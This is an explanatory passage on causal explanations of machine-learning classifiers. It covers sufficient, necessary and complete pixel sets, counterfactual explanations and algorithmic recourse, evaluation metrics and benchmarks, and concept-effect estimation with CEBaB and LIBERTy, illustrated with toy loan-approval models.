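*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) defines two further kinds of set. A necessary set is a minimal set of pixels whose masking changes the label. A complete set is both enough to produce the label and necessary for it. With "yes" as the fill value, either entry alone is sufficient for Model C's refusal, but both must be masked to change it, so the necessary set and the complete set each contain both entries.

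They also take into account confidence, the number between 0 and 1 that a model attaches to its label. In one example, ResNet50 labelled a picture "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A tiny set of pixels was enough to produce the same label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. A complete set raised the confidence to 0.76. When that set was masked, the model labelled the rest of the picture "toilet seat". Matching the original 0.6 required 82% of the picture, because some of the additional pixels lowered the confidence.

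Across three models and three sets of pictures, the sufficient sets found by ReX covered about 4% of the picture, which was enough to obtain the label, though sometimes barely. Sets that were complete and matched the original confidence covered about 53%, or 54% when LIME supplied the rankings. The 4% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much of a picture affects the model's output.

A sufficient set can also stop being sufficient when more of the picture is revealed. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that ResNet50 labelled "ladybug", the same label it gave the full picture. Revealing a few more pixels (10 in one part of the paper, 20 in another) changed the label to a young newt. Under Model C, by contrast, "no job" leads to a refusal whatever the other entry is. Researchers who explain models using formal logic require this stronger guarantee, that the result holds whatever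 values the other features take. Kelly and Chockler prove that their own definition is equivalent to the logic-based one if it covers every possible way of filling in the other features, but ReX normally checks against only one fill value.

### Independent pixels, fill values and multiple explanations

ReX assumes that masking one pixel leaves the others unchanged. Chockler and colleagues argue that this is correct for pictures, because the model receives data, and masking part of a picture does not change the rest of the data. Chockler and Halpern, however, suggested that pixels may be causally connected, and complained that no existing method took this into account.

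Both views make sense, but for different questions. The pixels are independent as inputs to the model, because a programmer can change any one of them separately. But removing a dog from the photographed scene would also remove its shadow, so the pixels showing each would change together. ReX cannot predict how the model would label the resulting photograph.

The fill value matters more in practice. In the loan example, suppose we keep the applicant's job entry and replace her savings entry with "yes". Model C still refuses her, so "no job" is sufficient. But if the fill value is "no", Model C refuses even a completely masked form, so the minimal sufficient set is empty. Both results are correct for the same form and model, and they differ only because the comparison has changed.

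By default, ReX sets masked pixels to 0 after the model's usual preprocessing of the picture, so they are not always black. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, acknowledge that virtually every picture masked this way is unlike those the model saw in training. They used ReX to compare 15 models on 1,000 pictures, and the average size of the minimal sets ranged from 5% to 25% of the picture. On the pictures with known labels, all 15 models had larger sets when they were wrong than when they were right.

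Kelly and colleagues interpret the size of a set as a measure of how concentrated a model's required information is, but they also suggest that it indicates how well the model handles strange, mostly masked pictures. Tests with a single fill value cannot separate these two properties. Kelly and Chockler's definitions allow other fills, such as another photograph, although their experiments also used 0. Anyone who relies on a minimal set should repeat the search with several fills to see whether the same region appears.

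A decision may have many minimal sets. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a cat that a model could recognise from its ears and nose, or from its tail and hind paws. ReX found four separate sets in one picture of a starfish, each sufficient for the label. Reporting only one would be accurate, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the model ignored the rest of the starfish.

The same problem could mislead our applicant. If a lender using Model C correctly reported "no job" as a sufficient reason for the refusal, she might not realise that "no savings" is another. She needs the necessary set to know everything that has to change. This set is closely related to a counterfactual explanation, which is an altered application that the model would approve.

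## Finding the smallest change that would reverse the decision

The loan form has only four possible versions, so trying them all will find the smallest change that would reverse the decision to refuse our applicant. If the entries are amounts of money, there are too many versions to try, and which change is smallest is also less clear.

Suppose that a fourth model, Model D, scores applicants on their income and debt, both in thousands of euros:

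score = 0.05 × income − 0.1 × debt

Model D approves anyone who scores at least 1. It refuses a man with an income of 30 and a debt of 12, because his score is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3. He would have scored exactly 1 if his income had been 14 higher, or if his debt had been 7 lower.

### Reaching the wanted output while staying close

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining decisions by such alternatives. Their counterfactual explanations state which other values of certain inputs would have produced a different output if all the other inputs had stayed the same. They therefore answer an input-level question. To find an altered input x′ that is close to the original input x and gives the wanted output y′, they solve

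min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is a penalty for missing the wanted output, and d is the distance between the two inputs. The software finds the best x′ for one value of λ, increases λ, and repeats this until the output is close enough to y′. The distance is

d(x, x′) = Σ over features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much people typically differ on feature k. It is the median of their distances from the median value. If it is 10 for income and 4 for debt, the man's income change has a distance of 14/10 = 1.4 and his debt change has a distance of 7/4 = 1.75. The income change is smaller, so the counterfactual explanation is that Model D would have approved him with an income of 44.

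This answer depends on how we measure distance. Without the scaling, the change of 7 in debt would be smaller than the change of 14 in income. If we kept the scaling but added up squared differences, the closest alternative would raise income by about 8.5 and lower debt by about 2.7. Wachter and colleagues prefer absolute differences because minimizing them tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation easier to understand.

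Wachter and colleagues show how much this matters with a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They looked for the smallest change that would have given each student an average prediction. Unscaled squared differences produced answers that included earlier grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. The scaled absolute differences produced more sensible answers, such as an exam score of 34 instead of 39. For both Black students in the example, the answer also changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depend on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that an answer that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race is irrelevant, just as the answer about the man's income does not show that Model D ignores debt.

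### Several answers, fixed features and realistic inputs

The man may be unable to earn 14 more, so a single answer may not help him. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, which searches for k answers c₁, …, cₖ at once by minimising

(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ))

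The last term rewards answers that differ from one another. For two answers, the determinant det(K) equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)², where d is the distance between them. It is 0 if the answers are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. The man's two alternatives are 1.4 + 1.75 = 3.15 apart, so the determinant is 0.94.

DiCE also changes the penalty for missing the desired output. If approval counts as 1 and the model approves anyone who scores above 0.5, penalising every output below 1 would push the answers further than necessary. DiCE stops penalising an answer once it passes the threshold by a small margin. It then resets features that changed only slightly to their original values, as long as the decision stays reversed.

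Users can tell DiCE which features may change and within what range. If the man's income is fixed, the only change that would reverse the decision is to reduce his debt by 7. Examples from Mothilal and colleagues show why such limits are necessary. One defendant would have got bail if he had been white, and one woman's predicted income would have risen above $50,000 if she had been married, finished professional school and worked longer hours. Mothilal and colleagues think the advice to marry probably reflects a correlation in the data. They also propose removing answers that break known causal rules, such as an answer that combines a higher degree with a lower age.

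Even if every feature can change, the altered input may describe a combination of traits that few people have. To avoid this, some methods search only among inputs that resemble the data. *NICE* (2021) starts from real cases, while C-CHVAE uses a neural network that has learned a compressed description of typical records. *PAR* (2026) objects that C-CHVAE checks whether its answers are outliers only after producing them, and that another method, FACE, works poorly with many features because it must estimate how common each combination of values is.

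### From an altered form to an action

Wachter and colleagues give two reasons for not using a causal model. First, people can use a counterfactual explanation to look for mistakes in their files, and a mistake in one entry need not affect the others. Second, an accurate causal model is hard to build and to explain to an applicant. These are good reasons when someone is checking a file. But they also want explanations to show people what to change to get a better decision in future, and what a person should change depends on how the features influence one another.

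Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, separate the two purposes. A counterfactual explanation describes an input that the model would approve, whereas recourse is an action that would get the person approved. They look for the cheapest set of interventions A:

minimise cost(A; x) subject to f(x_A) = y′

Here x_A is what the person's features would be after the interventions. The three steps for answering counterfactual questions give its value.

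Suppose that the man uses a fifth of any extra income to pay off debt. If he earned 10 more, his income would be 40 and his debt 10, giving a score of 2 − 1 = 1. He therefore needs to earn only 10 more, not 14. Karimi and colleagues give a similar example of someone with a salary of $75,000 who saves 30% of any increase. The nearest counterfactual explanation that changes her salary requires an increase of $25,000, but $10,000 is enough.

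The change given in the explanation can also be too small. If the man has to borrow for a car to take a better-paid job, each extra thousand of income might add 0.2 to his debt. If he earned 14 more, he would then owe 14.8 and score only 0.72, so Model D would refuse him again.

Karimi and colleagues prove that acting only on the features named in a counterfactual explanation is, in general, guaranteed to reverse the decision if and only if those features do not influence any others. In this example, the man's debt does not affect his income, so reducing the debt by 7 would reverse the decision, as the explanation implies.

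It is also not enough to find the nearest counterfactual first and add causal knowledge afterwards. If the MAD for debt were 6, reducing debt by 7 would have a distance of 1.17 and would be the nearest counterfactual. Someone who then considered only how to reduce the debt would miss a smaller change, earning 10 more, which measures 1 on the same scale.

These results assume that we know all the equations, that there are no hidden common causes, and that a person's recorded features determine their background factors exactly. The last assumption fails for our first applicant, because we can't tell from her lack of a job and savings whether she would save if employed. Under Model C, her nearest counterfactual changes both her employment and her savings, while finding a job alone gives her a 75% chance of approval (its probability of sufficiency for a person like her). The best available recourse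 may therefore be an action with a stated chance of success.

### Measuring the quality of an answer

Researchers usually judge counterfactual explanations by several measures. The table shows three of them for the man's two alternatives and for the result when earning 10 more also reduces his debt by 2.

| | Income +14 | Debt −7 | Income +10, which makes debt −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
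| Proximity (distance) | 1.4 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| Sparsity (features changed) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

**Validity** is the share of answers that obtain the wanted decision:

V = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x′ᵢ) = y′]

The term 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A valid answer can still be unreasonable. For example, telling every applicant to earn a million euros would be valid under Model D.

**Proximity** is the average distance between the original inputs and the answers. It does not measure effort, because two changes at the same distance can differ greatly in difficulty. The average can also mislead if a method fails on hard cases. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) tested methods on a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants. Its averages appear to cover only the cases where a method found a valid answer. Wachter's method had an average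 distance of 0.070, compared with 0.216 for a method called CoGS, but it found valid answers for only 74% of people, while CoGS found them for everyone.

**Sparsity** is the number of features that change:

S = (1/N) Σ (number of features k with xₖ ≠ x′ₖ)

Some researchers report the fraction of features that stay the same rather than how many change, so a higher number is better in some papers and worse in others. Changing one feature may still be harder than changing several, and it may cause other changes.

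The last column of the table shows how these measures can penalise good advice. Earning 10 more is easier than earning 14 more, but it scores worse on both proximity and sparsity because the measures count the resulting reduction in debt as an additional change. They only compare two forms and don't account for which changes follow automatically from others.

**Diversity** is the average distance between pairs of answers:

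D = [2 / (k(k − 1))] Σ over i < j of d(cᵢ, cⱼ)

The diversity of the man's two alternatives is 3.15. Diversity can be high even if he cannot carry out any of the alternatives, because adding an impossible one far from the others would increase it.

**Closeness to the data** has several measures. One, yNN, is the average distance from an answer to its y nearest neighbours z in the training data:

yNN = (1/N) Σ over i of (1/y) Σ over j of ‖x′ᵢ − zᵢⱼ‖

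Suppose that y is 1, that the past applicant most similar to the man's first alternative had an income of 46 and a debt of 12, and that the one most similar to his second had an income of 30 and a debt of 9. With the scaled distance above, the value is 0.2 for the first alternative and 1 for the second, so the first is more realistic.

For images and other complex inputs, *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (2019) introduced IM1 and IM2. Both use autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress an input and then rebuild it. They usually rebuild inputs well if these resemble their training data. With AE_new trained on cases that received the wanted output, AE_old on cases with the original output, and AE_all on all cases, the measures are

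IM1 = ‖x′ − AE_new(x′)‖² / (‖x′ − AE_old(x′)‖² + ε)

IM2 = ‖AE_new(x′) − AE_all(x′)‖² / (‖x′‖₁ + ε)

The small number ε prevents division by zero, and ‖x′‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in x′. Lower values of IM1 and IM2 are better. IM1 is low if x′ looks more like the new class than the old one, and IM2 is low if the two autoencoders produce similar reconstructions of x′. There is little reason to use either measure for Model D, which has only two features.

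A low IM1 does not prove that an input is realistic. Errors of 0.2 and 0.5 give a value of 0.4, but so do errors of 20 and 50, and the larger errors would suggest that x′ resembles neither class. IM2 can also be low when both autoencoders rebuild x′ equally badly. No measure of closeness to the data shows that a particular person could become like the people nearby. For example, a pensioner's altered form might describe a typical student.

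**The nearest-neighbour test** by Mothilal and colleagues estimates how much someone could learn about the model from the answers. It predicts that a new case will get the same decision as the original input or the answer, whichever is closest, and measures how often the model's decision matches. They drew 1,000 random cases at each of three distances around each original input. With at most 10 answers, the test predicted the model's decisions about as accurately as LIME did with 5,000 samples.

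With the man's two alternatives, the test gives the wrong prediction for a new applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 12. She is 1 away from the man and 0.4 away from his first alternative, so the test predicts approval, but her score is 0.8 and Model D refuses her. The error arises because the first alternative lies exactly on the threshold, while the test places the threshold halfway between the man and that alternative. The closest possible answers can therefore do badly in this test. Even a good result would not show that people reason from examples in this way, because showing that requires studies of users.

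**Speed** is the total time needed to find the answers, T = Σ tᵢ. For Model D, simple arithmetic is enough to find them. A fast method can still give poor answers, and its speed may depend on the model. In Ahmed and colleagues' results, Wachter's method consistently took less than a second only for linear models like Model D. With neural networks, it took about 40 seconds for up to 50 people, although they write that it consistently takes less than a second.

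None of these measures tests whether a change is causally possible. Such a test would require a causal model of the features, which the methods usually lack. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 review, classifies both Wachter's method and DiCE as not causal.

### What recent benchmarks found

Ahmed and colleagues compared 27 methods on four datasets and four kinds of model, with up to 50 refused people in each test. In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets. Both groups concluded that no method is best on every measure.

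Comparing methods by distance alone can be misleading because it ignores realism. On one of Ahmed and colleagues' credit datasets, with a linear model, Wachter's method had the shortest average distance of 22 methods, at 0.128. A method called CFVAE had the longest, at 2.137, and changed about 13 of the 20 features. But CFVAE's answers were the most realistic, as measured by their closeness to the training data, with a yNN of 0.026 compared with 0.170 for Wachter's method.

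Furman and colleagues found a similar conflict. CADEX produced the closest answers, but these could lie in regions with few real cases. C-CHVAE and PPCEF almost always found valid answers that fitted the data well. DiCE changed few features, but its answers were less realistic. Methods that search for one change to suit everybody can fail badly; one of them, AReS, worked for only 17% of people in a census dataset.

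Ahmed and colleagues' COMPAS results do not support their claim that changing few features often makes answers less realistic. With the linear model, Wachter's method changed one feature on average and had a yNN of 0.027, while ROAR changed all seven and had a yNN of 0.430.

A method's performance also depends on the model it explains. On the COMPAS data, CFVAE found valid answers for everyone when explaining the linear model but for only 38% of people when explaining the neural network. LARR's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Someone choosing a method should therefore test it on the model they need to explain.

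Neither benchmark shows which method gives the best recourse. Ahmed and colleagues plan to add methods based on causal models, and acknowledge that distance and the number of changed features are only substitutes for what people can do.

### Many answers for one person

Several counterfactuals can be equally close. If the MAD for debt were 5 instead of 4, both of the man's alternatives would have a distance of 1.4. Every mixture of the two that brings his score to 1, such as 8 more income and 3 less debt, would also have that distance. The lender would then have to choose which of infinitely many nearest counterfactuals to report.

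This choice matters because the answers could all be true yet serve different interests. A lender that wanted to avoid questions about race could report only answers that leave race unchanged. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different answers, chosen by considering what those people can change. This seems better than relying on one distance formula, although it makes each explanation longer.

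More varied answers usually require larger changes. Ahmed and colleagues used four methods to generate up to five answers per person on the German loan data. With a neural network, the answers from DiCE were about four times as far apart as those from Diverse Dist., but almost five times as far from the original application. The applicant may prefer a few nearby options to many distant ones, so it would be useful to let him state, before the search begins, which features he can change.

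### Answers that stop working

Lenders retrain their models as new data arrive, and the smallest changes are especially likely to stop working because they only just reach the threshold. Suppose the man spends a year increasing his income to 44, and meanwhile the lender changes the weight on debt from 0.1 to 0.11. His score is now 2.2 − 1.32 = 0.88, and the model refuses him again. If he had reduced his debt to 5 instead, he would have scored 0.95 and also been refused.

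Ahmed and colleagues tested seven methods for producing answers that are more likely to keep working after a model is retrained. They used the German loan data for the present model and a related dataset, South German Credit, for the future one. With neural networks, the share of answers that worked under both models ranged from 34% to 76% for six of the methods. For example, 92% of APAS's answers worked under the first model, but only 42% worked under both. LARR reached 100%, but it had found no valid answers for the neural network on the COMPAS data. The two datasets only stand in for a real lender's records before and after retraining, so these percentages do not predict how often real advice will fail.

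When several models fit the data about equally well, a change that reverses one model's decision may not reverse another's. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) therefore takes several models into account when searching for a change.

A simpler remedy is to aim above the threshold. If the man aimed for a score of 1.2 under the original model, he would need to raise his income by 18 instead of 14. His score under the retrained model would then be 2.4 − 1.32 = 1.08, which is enough for approval. But the extra increase would be unnecessary if the model stayed the same. The lender could instead promise to honour its original advice for a fixed period, so that the applicant would not bear the risk of a change that only the lender controls.

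## Measuring the effect of a concept, and scoring explanations against it

The man Model D refused wanted to know about his income and debt, which were inputs to the model. But when a model's inputs are letters or photographs, people usually ask about concepts, such as a writer's gender or work experience, rather than single words or pixels.

Suppose Model E reads a letter from each applicant and gives a probability of approval. It starts from 0.20, then adds 0.30 if the letter shows that the applicant has a job, adds 0.10 if it shows that they have savings, and subtracts 0.05 if it shows that they have children. As before, having a job leads to savings, and having children is unrelated to either. The first applicant has no job, savings or children, so Model E gives her a probability of 0.20.

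### The average effect and the effect in one case

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal concept effect as the average change in a model's output when an intervention changes a concept C from c to c′:

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

X is the text or picture, and E is the average over all the texts or pictures that could result from the intervention. For a single text x, the individual causal concept effect keeps the background factors behind that text the same:

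ICaCE(x) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), background factors of x] − f(x)

Jobs raise the share of applicants with savings from 20% to 80%, so the average effect of a job on Model E's output is 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.36. With a job, our applicant would have a 75% chance of having savings, so the effect for her is 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.375.

Both figures allow savings to change with the job. Goyal and colleagues instead change one concept and hold the others fixed, which gives an effect of 0.30. Researchers use the same name for both kinds of effect, so anyone reporting a concept effect should say which other concepts were allowed to change.

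Simply comparing existing letters would overstate the effect of savings, because people with savings are 60 percentage points more likely to have a job. Model E's average output is 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.28 higher for letters that show savings, although the effect of savings is only 0.10.

Goyal and colleagues demonstrated this error with pictures of a single bar. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using data in which 90% of horizontal bars were red and 90% of vertical bars were green. Recolouring a bar did not change the network's output, so the effect of colour was zero. But TCAV, a popular method for scoring concepts, gave colour the highest possible score. When 99% of horizontal bars and 1% of vertical bars in the training data were red, the network did use colour. The true effect was 0.58, but the plain difference in output between red and green bars was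 1.00.

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) applies the probability of sufficiency to changes in concepts when the model gives a decision instead of a score. This requires a causal model of the concepts and a way to turn concepts into inputs for the explained model.

### Rewriting the input

The most direct way to estimate a concept effect is to produce another version of the input, run the model on both versions and subtract one output from the other. People can write these versions, but this is slow and expensive.

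For pictures, Goyal and colleagues used an autoencoder that takes the concept as a separate input, which let them rebuild a compressed picture with a different colour. They either generated both pictures or started from a real one. For the heavily biased bars, generated pairs gave an effect of 0.59, close to the true 0.58, but starting from real pictures gave only 0.30. This underestimate is a serious weakness, because only the method that starts from a real picture can explain the model's output for that picture.

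They also propose two checks that would suit other methods. Changing the label itself should have a large effect, since a good digit classifier should respond if a 3 becomes a 7. A concept assigned by coin toss should have an effect close to zero, and their estimate was 0.003. Failing either check suggests that an estimate is badly wrong, though passing both does not prove that it is right.

For text, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, use a language model to rewrite the input. In their toy example, a restaurant review praises the lobster and decor but complains of a rude waiter, and the rewritten version has a friendly waiter. They instruct the language model to change one concept while keeping fixed the causes it shares with other concepts. Whether the concept's consequences should also stay fixed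 depends on the question. For our applicant, the language model would have to let her savings change to estimate the 0.375, but keep them the same to estimate the 0.30.

### Matching, erasure and concept attribution

**Matching** uses an existing text that has the new value of the concept and is otherwise similar to the original. For our applicant, this could be a letter from someone who has a job but no savings or children. Gat and colleagues found that matching could be up to 1,000 times faster than generating new text.

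The difficulty is deciding which texts are similar. One approach predicts the concepts in each text and looks for a text with the same values. Another uses an encoder, a network that turns each text into a list of numbers, and picks the text with the closest list. Gat and colleagues trained an encoder to place a text near its generated counterfactuals and far from texts in which the wrong concept had changed. Even with a good encoder, the match must come from the texts available. When Gat and colleagues added the correct human-written counterfactuals to the collection, their encoder's average error fell from 0.52 to 0.09.

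**Erasure** changes the numbers inside the model instead of its input. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to detect the concept from these numbers, removes the direction the classifier relied on, and repeats the process. A newer method, LEACE, uses a formula to remove all information about the concept that a linear classifier could detect. The estimated effect is the resulting change in output. Erasure requires access to the model's internals and can only remove a concept, so it could estimate the effect of not mentioning a job but not of changing a writer from a woman to a man.

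**Concept attribution** scores concepts without producing a counterfactual. TCAV also trains a classifier to find a direction v that represents the concept, and then calculates

TCAV = share of inputs x for which ∇g(h(x)) · v > 0

Here h(x) is the list of numbers in one layer of the network, and g is the rest of the network, which turns those numbers into an output. The score is the share of inputs for which a small step in the concept's direction would raise the output. It does not measure the size of the effect, because it would be 1 even if every step raised the output by a tiny amount. ConceptSHAP instead applies the Shapley formula with concepts as the team members.

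All these methods examine the model's behavior or internals, and none relies on a language model's stated reasons.

### CEBaB: reviews that people rewrote

Ordinary datasets contain only one version of each letter, so they cannot show which estimates are right. Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, built a benchmark that supplies the missing versions:

1. They collected 2,299 restaurant reviews from the website OpenTable.
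2. Paid workers rewrote each review so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, negative or unmentioned, while everything else stayed the same.
3. Five workers labelled the aspects in each text, and five gave the whole text one to five stars.

One dataset contains 15,089 texts, made up of reviews and versions of them edited to change a particular aspect. In 99% of the edits, most workers agreed that the aspect had changed as intended. Researchers can run a model on two versions of a review to get a reference effect, then compare an explanation against it.

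Comparing the reference effects with people's ratings also shows whether the model gives each concept the right weight. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language model, to predict the star ratings. Changing the food from bad to good raised its prediction by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84 in people's ratings. The same change in service raised it by 1.42 stars, compared with 0.98 in people's ratings, so BERT gave service too much weight.

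When Abraham and colleagues compared explanation methods, a simple matching method did best. It picked another review that a classifier predicted to have the required aspect labels. Only INLP and a method that predicts the model's output from the aspect labels equalled it on any measure. But the matching method was given the change whose effect it had to estimate, while TCAV, ConceptSHAP and INLP were not, so part of its advantage may have come from this extra information.

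### LIBERTy: texts from a known causal model

People who rewrite reviews have to guess what the writer would have said. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid this by inventing the process that produces the texts. One of their three datasets consists of personal statements by job applicants:

1. **Write a causal model.** Gender, race and age influence education, which influences work experience, volunteering and so on. Every concept has an equation with a background term.
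2. **Create an applicant.** Draw the background terms at random and calculate the concepts. Also draw a persona, which includes details such as a family anecdote, and a template based on the structure of a real statement.
3. **Write the statement.** The language model GPT-4o writes it from the concepts, persona and template.
4. **Intervene.** Change one concept and recalculate those that depend on it, with the same background terms.
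5. **Write the statement again.** GPT-4o uses the new concepts but the same persona and template.
6. **Compare.** Run the explained model on both statements. The difference in output is the reference effect.

These are the three steps for answering a counterfactual question, applied to a causal model that includes the writing. Toker and colleagues set GPT-4o to always choose the most likely next piece of text, because random choices would be a background factor they could not hold fixed.

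The equation for education is

education = round[0.4 × (race + age + gender) + background term]

The result must lie between 0 (high school) and 3 (doctorate). Suppose an applicant is a White woman aged 33 to 44, with a background term of 0.2. The dataset codes her race as 2, her gender as 0 and her age as 1, so the formula gives 0.4 × (2 + 0 + 1) + 0.2 = 1.4, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. If she were a man, it would give 1.8, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. The second statement would therefore describe a man with a master's degree.

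In the other datasets, a model uses an interview to predict whether a nurse will experience violence at work, or a forum post about someone's symptoms to predict which of three diseases they have. Altogether there are 3,247 pairs of texts, with average lengths of about 310 to 350 words. CEBaB's reviews are much shorter, and its four aspects do not influence one another.

### Error distance and order-faithfulness

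Error distance is the average distance between the reference effects and the effects an explanation gives. Order-faithfulness measures whether the explanation puts the effects in the right order. One explanation can score better than another on one measure and worse on the other, as the following example shows. The reference effects in the example are for our applicant's letter under Model E, with one concept changed at a time and the others held fixed.

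| Change to the letter | Reference effect | Method one | Method two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a job | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Has savings | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Has children | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Method one's errors are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, which average 0.15. Method two's are 0.18, 0.18 and 0, which average 0.12. Method two has the lower average error but wrongly ranks savings above a job, while method one doubles every effect but gets the order right. Method one is therefore better for finding out what affects Model E most. Halving its scores would also make them exactly right, whereas no such rescaling could correct method two's.

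Real models often have several outputs, such as a probability for each star rating, so each effect is a list of numbers. Abraham and colleagues compare a reference effect r with an explanation m in three ways:

- **Euclidean distance:** ‖r − m‖, which depends on both direction and size.
- **Cosine distance:** 1 − (r · m) / (‖r‖ ‖m‖), which depends only on direction.
- **Norm difference:** | ‖r‖ − ‖m‖ |, which depends only on size.

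Toker and colleagues report the average of the three distances. If Model E outputs the probabilities of approval and refusal, the reference effect of a job is (0.30, −0.30), and method one gives (0.60, −0.60). The distances are 0.42, 0 and 0.42, so the reported error would be 0.28. This does not mean the explanation is off by 28 percentage points.

Gat and colleagues introduced order-faithfulness, a yes-or-no property that a method has if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger causal effect. They consider it necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that take time series as input. Toker and colleagues turned order-faithfulness into a score. For each pair of concept changes, they check whether the explanation orders the effects correctly for each of the model's outputs. The score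 is the average share of correct orderings.

Gat and colleagues also prove that any method that uses only observed data gets the order of effects wrong in some situation, because a hidden common cause can reverse the order of two effects without changing the data. They prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful if the explained model's average output for those counterfactuals is the same as under a real intervention. A language model's rewritten texts may not meet this condition.

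### Why the ranking reversed

Gat and colleagues tested generated counterfactuals on CEBaB, and Toker and colleagues tested them on LIBERTy. Both groups explained five models and averaged the same three distances.

| Method | CEBaB error | LIBERTy error | LIBERTy order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.28–0.32 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
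| Matching with a general sentence encoder | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with an encoder fine-tuned for the task | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Random text with the new concept value | 0.66 | – | – |
| Erasure with LEACE | – | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The CEBaB figures use one match or generated text for each estimate, while matching on LIBERTy averages three matches, so rankings within a column are more informative than differences between columns. The figures for erasure cover only the disease dataset and three models. On that dataset, generated counterfactuals did slightly worse than erasure, with an error of 0.67 and an order-faithfulness of 0.36, so erasure is not necessarily the worst method.

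Generated counterfactuals were easily the best method on CEBaB, but on LIBERTy they did worse than every kind of matching. Their order-faithfulness of 0.49 is about what a random ordering of the effects would give, if there are no ties.

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the source of the reference effects. On CEBaB, a person changed a few words and left the rest alone, as a language model also does. They therefore argue that CEBaB tests how well a method imitates human editing, whereas LIBERTy tests whether the method follows the process that produced the text.

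Model E shows how this could matter. If a language model or a person added a job to our applicant's letter and changed nothing else, the measured effect would be 0.30. LIBERTy's procedure would also give her savings if her background factors made her someone who saves when employed, and the reference effect would then be 0.40.

But missing consequences cannot explain the whole reversal. In the disease dataset, five of the seven symptoms influence no other symptom, so an accurate edit of one of them would leave out no consequences. Yet generated counterfactuals did worse there than on either of the other datasets. Matching on predicted concepts also tries to keep every other concept the same, and its average error was much lower. Toker and colleagues also tried telling the language model to keep all other concepts fixed. On the job applications, this gave a lower error (0.54 compared with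 0.57) and better order-faithfulness (0.58 compared with 0.54) than instructions that let consequences change. They nevertheless describe the latter instructions as the best and used them in the main experiments.

Differences in wording may be another cause. GPT-4o wrote the texts used for matching and the reference counterfactuals, but Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the edits. If GPT-4o has a typical way of describing mild dizziness, a model trained on its texts may respond less to Gemini's description. This would fit Toker and colleagues' observation that matches come from the same distribution as the reference texts. Repeating the experiment with GPT-4o as the editor would test this explanation.

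Fine-tuned matching is also less reliable than its average results suggest. It uses an encoder trained to predict the same label as the explained model. On CEBaB, a similar method did no better than picking texts at random, possibly because such an encoder places texts with the same predicted label close together. The match would then tend to get the same output as the original, making the estimated effect too small. On LIBERTy, fine-tuned matching had an error of only 0.16 when the explained model was DeBERTa-v3, which is closely related to the encoder and was trained on the same task. The error was 0.48 for GPT-4o, where simpler kinds of matching did almost as well.

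### What the reference effects depend on

Language models wrote all of LIBERTy's texts, so 13 people checked their quality. They rated the counterfactuals 4.4 out of 5 for plausibility and found 94% of the concept values in the texts, but only 85% in the job applications. If GPT-4o leaves an applicant's race out of both statements, changing the race cannot directly affect the explained model, so some of the reference effects in this dataset may be too small.

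Rewriting a whole text can also change details that aren't in any equation. In one interview, a nurse first trained for a higher licence and then found his calling as a licensed practical nurse. After an intervention on gender, which also changed the nurse's department, the nurse had trained as a licensed practical nurse from the start, to get into the field quickly. The reference effect includes the model's response to this new story. Toker and colleagues call the reference effects exact, which is true by their definition because GPT-4o's writing is part of the causal model. But someone asking about the effect of gender would probably not want to include the effect of the changed story.

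All the language models in the LIBERTy experiments date from 2024 or earlier. A newer model might make better edits, but it could not infer from a single statement how an invented equation links gender to education. Giving a model the equations would be a more informative test than using a stronger model.

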